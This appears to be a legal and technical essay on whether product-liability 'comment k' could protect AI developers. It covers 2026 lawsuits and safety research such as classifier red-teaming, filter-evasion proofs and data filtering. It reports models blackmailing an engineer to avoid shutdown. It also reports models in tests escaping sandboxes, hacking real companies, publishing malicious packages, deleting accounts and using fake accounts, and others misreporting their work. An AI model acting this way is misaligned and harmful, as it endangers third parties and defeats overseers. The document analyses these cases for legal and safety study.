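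The Florida State University case is about violence against other people. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people there and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused student on weapons and on when and where he would find the most victims, and that OpenAI denies wrongdoing. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* describes the argument by Joshi's lawyers that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone when police might need to investigate. In the negligence claim, which CyberScoop quotes, Joshi blames the "unsafe product conditions of ChatGPT".

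In September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. The judge doesn't appear to have ruled yet. OpenAI could win on these arguments about foreseeability and duty without the court deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its dangers are unavoidable.

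### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states say OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouraging suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also object to how the company collects children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

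Comment k is not a defense to a charge of deception, and invoking it could make OpenAI's position worse. A company that invokes the comment has to say that nobody knows how to make its product safe, and that it gave proper warning of this. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI used its nonprofit status, its promises about safety research and its age ratings to look safer than it was, and they could quote such a statement against the company's advertising. A vaccine maker can admit to a known rate of severe reactions without contradicting its own label, but a developer that has promised safety would contradict itself by arguing that safety was impossible.

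Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on November 12, seeking a court order rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is about models that act without human direction, beginning with the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. Because the groups rely on unfair competition law, they don't need to show that anyone sold a defective product, so they can also complain about what happens inside the companies.

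### Whether anyone has applied comment k

As of early December 2026, no court ruling or law review article appears to have applied comment k to a frontier model. A developer's lawyers may have listed it in an answer, since they often list every possible defence, but no judge seems to have had to rule on it. A defendant needs comment k only after a court has treated the model as a product and the plaintiff has a viable design-defect claim, and *Garcia*, the case that came closest to that point, settled.

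So whether the legal category fits AI models depends on how closely they resemble the products Prosser had in mind. Misuse, harm to bystanders and developers' ability to change a model after release all complicate the comparison.

### Misuse

Comment k is about products that are unsafe for their "intended and ordinary use". The rabies vaccine, for example, paralysed some people who took it as directed. Much of the worst harm that people fear from AI would come from criminals using a dual-use capability for a purpose the developer forbids, and on a plain reading comment k does not cover such misuse.

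OpenAI called Adam Raine's conversations misuse because misuse can defeat or reduce a claim, but a developer that wants the protection of comment k has to argue that the injury came from ordinary use. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, and often do, but a judge will eventually make them choose.

A decent reply is that product law already treats some misuse as part of ordinary use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker must take collisions into account in its design because they are foreseeable, even though they are not a car's intended use. A plaintiff hurt by a hacker will want to argue that developers must likewise take foreseeable hacking into account when they design models. If the court agrees, the developer can answer that the danger therefore also arises in ordinary use for the purposes of comment k. It would be odd for a court to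 count hacking as ordinary use when deciding whether the developer can be liable, but not when considering the developer's defence.

In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, objected more broadly to rules that hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models. He argued that makers of general tools can't prevent misuse, because a tool that can do almost anything can also do almost any harmful thing. He concluded that the law should regulate how people use models rather than their development.

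Howard is probably right about weights that anyone can download and retrain. The comparison with ordinary tools is weaker for a hosted model. A pen maker never sees what its customers write, but ChatGPT's conversations pass through OpenAI's computers, and Joshi's complaint is largely about what the company should have done with them. Even where Howard is right, his argument differs from comment k because it suggests that the toolmaker should not be liable in the first place, much as nobody expects a knife company to pay for a stabbing. Henderson and Twerski's engineless car illustrates that a danger inseparable from a product's usefulness does not by itself make the product "unavoidably unsafe" in Prosser's sense.

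### Bystanders

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, at the house they shared in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His estate then sued OpenAI in federal court over his own death. Both suits claim strict liability. In a purely procedural ruling in April 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the son's case because he doubted that the mother's case would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

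Two courts may thus consider the same conversations, one in the son's case and one in the case of the mother he killed. Prosser's reasoning suits the son's case much better, because he used the chatbot and could at least have read a warning. His mother had no part in his choice to use it, and a warning on his screen would not have alerted her to the danger.

Section 402A was written for users and consumers, and in 1965 the American Law Institute expressly took no position on anyone else. Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia*. The California Supreme Court had already gone further in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), reasoning that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers because buyers can inspect the product and choose a different one. That reasoning is hard to reconcile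 with letting comment k block a bystander's claim as easily as a patient's.

The best answer comes from vaccines themselves, Prosser's favourite kind of product. They protect many people who never take them, by slowing the spread of disease, and occasionally they injure such people too. The old oral polio vaccine contained live virus, which a vaccinated baby could pass on to its parents. A similar case can be made for AI. Ramakrishnan emphasizes models' benefits to people who don't use them, and a company that uses a model to repair widely used software protects millions of people who will never hear about it. The Washington pesticide decision also supports this case, since the court was willing to consider comment k even though the injured people were farmworkers and not the buyers.

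This answer deals fairly well with the comment's requirement that the benefits justify the risk, but it doesn't address the requirement of a warning. In *Givens v. Lederle* (1977), a mother who had caught polio from her child's vaccination won against the manufacturer because it had not warned her adequately. A doctor's office could have given her the leaflet, but nobody can give one to every possible victim of a hacker.

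### Models that change after release

A developer can replace a hosted model overnight or cut off a single user, whereas a drug company can't change or disable pills it has already sold. For example, in a San Francisco case from April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

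The date of sale is also hard to determine when a model is sold by subscription. That date matters under Idaho's version of comment k, because a safer design counts only against sales made after it appears. A monthly subscriber may get a different model in December than in November. If every conversation counts as a new supply of the product, the developer would have to be able to justify its design at the time of each conversation.

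A developer can fairly reply that being able to change a model doesn't mean knowing which change would make it safe. A company might be able to replace a model within an hour but have no better one available. Drugs are also less fixed than the comparison suggests. The formula stays the same, but manufacturers must keep watching for new dangers and revise their labels when they find them.

But a developer that relied on this reply could let the plaintiff use its release notes as strong evidence against it. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the defendant disputes that the improvement was feasible, as a developer that invokes comment k does. In California's courts, the plaintiff may not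 need the exception, since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) allows such evidence in strict liability cases.

Downloaded weights are more like a pill, since the developer cannot alter or recall them, so the objection about changeability mostly does not apply. But Ramakrishnan argues that product liability will not cover many open releases, because it depends on commercial sale or distribution. Developers of these models are therefore among the least likely to need comment k.

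### Sharkey's case for product liability

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Catherine Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product regardless of whether it is tangible. She would allow a claim to proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. She sees this as the next step in the development of products liability law. Early in the twentieth century, cars led courts to let injured people sue manufacturers with whom they had no contract, and mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability.

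This is a persuasive account of why the law changes, but it has problems as a definition of "product". Flying is still a service even though a badly run airline exposes many people to grave harm, and a toy is plainly a product even if it could hurt only one child at a time.

Sharkey's other main reason for product liability is that lawsuits bring out information. Trials before approval can't reveal everything about a drug, because far more people, and more varied people, take it afterwards. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for side effects, and regulators can then use what it finds. Sharkey wants the same for AI, ideally alongside official review before release, and she thinks lawsuits can fill in until such review exists. A broad version of comment k is especially awkward for her medical model because it would weaken design claims while AI has no equivalent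 of the FDA, which is when she relies on litigation most.

Sharkey also argues that developers can be responsible for what others build on their models. She cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court said a company selling bare turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that someone else added. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have a duty to act if it learns that users are retraining the model to make sexual images of children.

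That may be good policy, but it goes further than the case. *DeVries* was a maritime law decision, and it applied where the product required the dangerous part and the combination was likely to be dangerous for its intended uses. An image generator works well without abusive training material. Sharkey's argument about component suppliers is stronger, since California already holds them to the same standard as other manufacturers, and Conway let the claim against Google proceed on a similar theory.

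### Geistfeld on malfunctions

Mark Geistfeld, another torts scholar, proposed a more detailed scheme for self-driving cars in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), based on what buyers are entitled to expect. If the hardware fails or a programming error makes the car swerve into a wall, the car has malfunctioned, and the manufacturer is strictly liable. The injured person doesn't have to find the faulty line of code or propose a better one. But a car that is working properly will still crash occasionally. For those crashes, the manufacturer would have met its obligations if it had shown through testing before sale that the system was reasonably safe overall and had warned buyers about the remaining risk.

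The second half is close to comment k's bargain, though Geistfeld reaches it through the ordinary rules on design and warnings. This approach works for cars because people agree on what a car is supposed to do and engineers can count crashes per mile. General-purpose models have no comparable unit of use. A developer could measure how often its model invents a medical fact or helps with a cyberattack, but would still have to decide how to weigh those figures against the value of everything else the model does.

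The idea of a malfunction applies better to AI models. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager has failed by any ordinary standard, and so has an agent that buys eggs nobody ordered. But a model that writes effective malware for a criminal has done what its user wanted, so the idea does little to help the criminal's victims. When a model does malfunction, a court that followed Geistfeld would probably be reluctant to apply comment k, which excuses a danger that comes with a properly made product. A plaintiff would say that a product that malfunctions was not properly made. Developers would answer that occasional malfunctions are part of how language models currently work, and that the comment's passage on new and experimental drugs was meant for such products.

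### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers to base AI law on negligence. His first reason is that product liability leaves too much out. If thieves steal a model's weights from a badly guarded server and use them in an attack, there is no product claim because the developer sold nothing. The same is true of a model that causes damage while the developer is using it internally, and of many open releases. Product liability also offers little recourse against a developer that gives a dangerous but properly working model to the wrong customer. Negligence can cover all of these cases. Jane Doe's lawyers seem to have reasoned similarly, since the first claim in her *Complaint* (2026) is negligent entrustment, while the strict product liability claims come third and fourth.

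Ramakrishnan also worries that jurors in a product case concentrate on the finished product and on what consumers could expect from it. With a trained model, much of the useful evidence is about procedure, such as how long the developer tested the model and whether it ignored its own staff's warnings. Jurors can understand that evidence much more easily than they can evaluate billions of numerical weights. A focus on consumers may also lead them to give too little weight to other people the model affects. Ramakrishnan accepts that treating models as products may be "warranted, on balance", but he thinks the case for it is weaker than many of his colleagues assume.

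This is a good argument for keeping negligence available, but it is weaker as a reason to abandon product liability. A plaintiff can bring both claims, as the Raines have, and the gaps in product liability don't harm people whose injuries it covers.

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence has gaps too. A person who has lost only money or suffered only emotional harm usually can't recover damages, so a customer cheated by a company's AI sales agent might have no claim against a careless developer. He proposes that courts draw on criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs, and require developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be illegal for a person. Plaintiffs also have to prove carelessness, which is expensive when the evidence is inside the company. He therefore wants to extend the malfunction rule to negligence, so that a plaintiff who showed that the model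 had clearly malfunctioned could go to the jury without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

He has doubts about how any liability affects developers' willingness to investigate risks, and he also wants regulation. But his malfunction rule alone would remove much of comment k's value. If courts adopted it, plaintiffs could bring a negligence claim, which on most readings the comment doesn't block, and get one of the main advantages of strict liability, an easier burden of proof. A developer could then persuade a court that its model was unavoidably unsafe and still face a jury whenever the model had plainly malfunctioned.

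## Proofs and experiments on whether model hazards can be removed

A developer that wants the protection of comment k must first meet the condition that nobody can make the product safe in the present state of knowledge. Computer scientists have published proofs that perfect safety is impossible, which seem to satisfy this condition, but courts like those in Idaho and Arkansas ask whether a safer design was available.

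### Why newly trained models make things up

One set of proofs concerns hallucination, in which a model states a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Their proof starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half the statements are of each kind. Any language model can do this, because it gives every possible statement a probability. You call a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors) and an error if it isn't. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates will sort badly. The authors prove that it will also write falsehoods, at a rate of at least

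2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since there are only two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the total probability it gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its score just by rescaling its probabilities. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

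But customers normally use a model that has had further training, which can change its calibration. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" states that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only the first stage of training. Its counterexample is a program that would be a terrible chatbot but would never hallucinate, because it answers only what it can with a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

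They partly blame the remaining hallucinations on how the industry grades its models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore one that abstains. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would gain one. A model with probability *p* of being right would then score *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.9.

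A plaintiff suing over a medical fact that a chatbot invented could offer this proposal as a feasible alternative design. That would be awkward for the developer, partly because three of the proposal's four authors worked at OpenAI. The developer's best reply is that a model which abstains more often is less useful. This reply has some theoretical support. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. But those proofs don't show that any particular chatbot has struck the right balance between these two failures.

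A court would also have to check how a theorem defines hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that belongs to the collection of documents the training text came from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out, and nobody could sue over such a statement.

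### Why an outside filter can't catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters, the separate programs that screen requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take almost no time to create but a fairly long computation to open. Suppose a puzzle hides a harmful request, and the model runs long enough to open it but the filter doesn't. The filter then can't distinguish this request from a harmless one, so it has to let both through or block both.

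The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are hard to open, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't fully inspect its internals. It also needs a specially constructed model, and the authors admit that this model's behaviour may be contrived. In response, they cite a 2016 case in which thieves used a seemingly artificial weakness in Ethereum's smart contracts to steal more than $60 million. A second theorem, about screening answers, allows the filter to run for longer than the model but assumes that nobody can directly check whether an answer is harmful.

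That is a fair warning to engineers, but it would not help a defendant much. The theorem shows that some model exists which no fast outside filter can make safe. It doesn't show that the defendant's model is like that, or that filters often fail in practice. The paper also concludes that a model's judgment has to be part of the model itself, and so recommends a different design.

The claim that no safeguard stops every attack is much weaker than the claim that no available design would have been safer at an acceptable cost. A mower whose blade brake takes half a second to work will eventually cut somebody, but a mower without a brake can still be defective. Likewise, a model could be defective for lacking a safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100, even though that safeguard, like the mower's brake, would not make it completely safe.

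The proofs are more useful to a developer when somebody is hurt despite the best available safeguards, because they help explain why some danger remained. A court still needs measurements to decide whether the developer had installed those safeguards.

### Leaving weapons knowledge out of the training text

The most direct way to keep a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon is to never teach it the relevant biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from an unfiltered collection of text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the collection. In a gentler version, for the last part of training, a small language model read the flagged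 documents and restored the harmless ones.

The researchers tested the models with exam questions about biology related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and knowledge of law and history. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

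The effect of filtering also lasted longer than that of earlier safeguards for downloadable models, which have typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, using 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed.

This evidence has large gaps. The models were small and weak by current standards, and they hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from doing laboratory work. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. In these experiments, adding another safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination tested withstood every attack.

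The method also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering could help keep a model from assisting a bioterrorist but would do little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a teenager that life is hopeless.

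### Screening requests and answers

A developer can leave the knowledge in the model and put a second program, called a classifier, between the model and the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a large expense for a company with millions of users.

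A year later, the compute needed had fallen sharply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This classifier used about 50% more compute than the old system, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations on to it. In the final version, the first stage reads internal signals that the model already produces while writing, so it adds almost no compute.

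To test these systems, Anthropic had people try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a breach as serious if a single method worked on more than five of the eight questions and got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious breaches | Test queries | Queries per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
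| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | about 113,000 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | about 114,000 |

Luck could easily explain the apparent improvement over the 2025 design, since the middle row has only two breaches. The systems also protected different models, and the reward scheme for testers changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version did better than all of these, and that in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a method that got full detail on all eight questions. But experts outside the reward scheme did find such methods for the two-stage version after a lot of effort.

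The drawbacks of the classifiers are clearer than the benefits. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier. Starting from the 23.7% overhead reported for the first system, that works out to roughly 1%. These figures all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but Anthropic would find it hard to disown them in court. They would also help a plaintiff suing a competitor that had not used classifiers.

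The classifiers depend on signals from inside the model, which also means that Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't straightforwardly apply to them. The theorem is about filters without access to such signals.

### Training a model to behave better

Filters and classifiers target forbidden subjects. The lawsuits over suicides and delusions are mostly about how a model behaves, and so are worries about agents that do things nobody asked for. To address these problems, a developer has to change the model's tendencies.

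*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. When a fictional scenario gave a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, the model sometimes acted unethically. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the stories also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same result with a much smaller set of quite different examples, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma instead of facing one itself. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the principles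 Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

They also found that training directly on imitations of the test could improve the test score without much improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could therefore show a court comparing designs an excellent score on a well-known test, even though the model is no safer when customers use it.

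Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. He says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that the effects of training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs tended to disappear after it was trained in step-by-step reasoning. On realistic tests of chat and agentic work, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the improvement survived later training.

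The two Anthropic accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that the obvious training generalized badly, and they warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations. These findings suggest that developers can often reduce a failure they have already identified and measured, but can't be confident about failures they haven't thought of. A developer would therefore have a better argument under comment k if its agent did something unforeseen than if its chatbot flattered a delusional user, since sycophancy is one of the best-known failures.

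Reducing sycophancy may also take little computation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception, without making the model much less capable. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

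A developer sued over a suicide would have trouble arguing that nobody knew how to make its chatbot less sycophantic. It could fairly object, though, that a benchmark for sycophancy doesn't resemble months of conversation with a desperate teenager.

Researchers disagree about how well behaved current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AIs play down problems in their work and sometimes describe it so persuasively that reviewers credit them with things they haven't achieved.

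Lindsey adds that safety could get worse over time, because developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. A safeguard that worked on last year's model may therefore work less well on this year's. The law, however, tends to treat whatever was feasible last year as feasible now, on the assumption that knowledge only accumulates.

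### Hazards that come with the skill

Specialist weapons knowledge seems separable from a model's other capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues removed much of it with little visible loss elsewhere, and Anthropic's classifiers block questions about it while affecting few other users. Both methods work because few people need that information for innocent purposes and because it is fairly easy to recognise.

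Finding software flaws is different because defenders need the same ability as criminals, and the code doesn't show which of them is asking. The relevant training text is ordinary code, bug reports and textbooks, so filtering it out would also remove much of the model's programming ability. A classifier that blocked every request to look for flaws would block requests from the people who maintain the software.

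Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, think that most misuse is like this. A phishing email might mention a deadline and ask you to open an attachment, and the harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. They argue that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They make the same argument about biology. The hard parts of making a weapon, such as obtaining materials and keeping cultures alive, mostly involve general biology questions, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering.

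They are persuasive about email but less so about biology. The filtering experiment, published the following year, suggests that a developer can remove a lot of specialist knowledge from a model while losing little else. But its exam questions tested facts, so it doesn't answer their point about general help in the laboratory. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or where people use it.

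In practice, you can find out which kind of hazard you're dealing with by removing it and measuring which other abilities the model loses. The answer also depends on the methods available. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) studies a way of training a model that confines dual-use knowledge to modules the developer can switch on or off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for hosted models, which could look up sensitive material only for users the developer trusts. If methods like these work at full scale, a developer could sell a model that finds security flaws to security teams and a safer version to everyone else, even if the ability itself can't be made safe.

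### Where the safeguard sits

If safety depends mostly on context, developers have a better argument that no redesign of the model would have prevented the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious links, which other companies run. They still write that, morally, developers should bear some of the costs of harmful use because they profit from beneficial use. But they concede that the law has no tool to make developers do so.

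McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering judges a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on frontier models usually considers dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model escaping human control. Comment k follows the traditional approach because it refers to a product's "intended and ordinary use". A company that builds a homework tutor on someone else's model is in a much better position to apply that approach than the model's developer.

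Hosting a model also gives its developer information about context, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is valuable. Malicious intent is hard to judge from a single request but much easier to judge by looking back over hundreds from the same account, perhaps after an attack has come to light. Monitoring by the service can therefore sometimes detect misuse even when the model can't. In a lawsuit over a hosted model, the plaintiff could propose better monitoring, rather than a change to the model, as the alternative design.

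Developers lose that option once people can download the weights, because nobody monitors those users, who can also remove the other safeguards. Most of the safeguards that work on a hosted model are therefore unavailable to a developer committed to releasing its weights, and this is probably the best technical case for calling any AI product unavoidably unsafe.

The weak point in the developer's defense is the decision to release the weights. A plaintiff would say that hosting the model was a safer alternative, and the Washington court in the Phosdrin case was willing to compare one product with another. The developer would answer that a hosted model doesn't serve the same purpose, since researchers want weights they can examine and companies want to run models on their own computers. That answer is reasonable, but its strength would depend on how broadly the judge described the product's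 purpose, much as the outcome did in the Colorado birth control pill case.

### A classifier under the Arkansas factors

Suppose that in June 2026 a developer started selling a hosted frontier model trained to refuse dangerous requests but without classifiers, and a customer used its answers to make a chemical weapon. Whether this was ordinary use of the model is a separate question. Under *West v. Searle*, the judge would compare the model as sold with the same model protected by classifiers like Anthropic's.

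The risk avoided is the hardest factor to measure. Testers needed about 114,000 queries per serious breach of the two-stage system, and the final version was harder to breach. Nobody knows how many real attackers would give up, and the developer would argue that a determined attacker could have used a different model. But a successful attack could kill many people, so even a modest reduction in its probability is worth a lot.

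Running the classifiers would add something like 1% to computing costs. The developer would also have to build the classifiers and pay people to test them. That might be a burden for a small company, but not for one that trains frontier models. The protected model does everything the unprotected one does, except that it refuses about one exchange in 2,000. Some of those refusals will affect chemists who have good reasons for asking.

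On relative safety, the judge should also ask whether the classifier creates dangers of its own. It might block a nurse who urgently needs to know how a nerve agent affects a patient. A developer could reduce that danger by exempting hospitals, and it is much smaller than the danger of helping someone make the agent.

Arkansas puts the burden of proof on the seller, and this seller would almost certainly lose. The method was public in January 2026 and added little overhead, so a model sold without it five months later was not unavoidably unsafe with respect to chemical weapons. Before January 2025, when Anthropic published its first results, the developer would have had a much better case. Between those dates, it could at least have pointed to the 23.7% overhead. If it had installed the classifiers and someone had still bypassed them, it could plausibly have called the remaining risk unavoidable.

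The comparison is much harder for hacking into a hospital than for chemical weapons. A classifier strict enough to stop the intruder would presumably refuse far more than one exchange in 2,000, and many of the people refused would be trying to fix the hospital's software. The developer might therefore win on hacking and lose on chemical weapons with the same model.

For a downloadable model, the plaintiff would have to propose filtering the training data instead. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing used in training, and its effect survives a good deal of retraining. But O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated this only on small models, and the developer would say that nobody had shown it works on a large one. The plaintiff could point out that several leading developers say they already filter their training text for harmful material. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of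 them has explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the results, so the plaintiff might have to get that evidence from the defendant's competitors.

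## Incident reports and release decisions by AI developers

To use comment k, a developer would also have to show that it prepared its model properly and that the remaining risk is known and reasonable. A drug maker can support both claims with batch records and trial results. The nearest equivalents for AI models are incident reports and decisions to hold a model back, and there were many of both in 2026.

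### Break-ins during safety tests

After OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in an environment connected with the testing firm Irregular. A later search found a fourth. Anthropic analyses them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

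Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email account to register, and searched for phone numbers, and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before finding a free email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently security firms' scanners. One leaked its login details, which the model used to get into the firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into other organisations'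 systems, but stopped after identifying a target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the quit command failed and it then broke into a stranger's machine.

Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their AI models. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

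In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain that case.

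### Faulty tests and reckless models

Comment k gives the developer no defence if a badly built test caused the harm, because ordinary care would have prevented it. If the model's own behaviour caused the harm, the developer can at least argue that nobody knew how to remove that behaviour.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes the first view of the OpenAI case. McKerchar calls it more of a containment story than an attacker story and thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic's first account was similar. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

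By September the company had changed its mind. It still believed that isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents, but it had also found that the models were reckless and prone to biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

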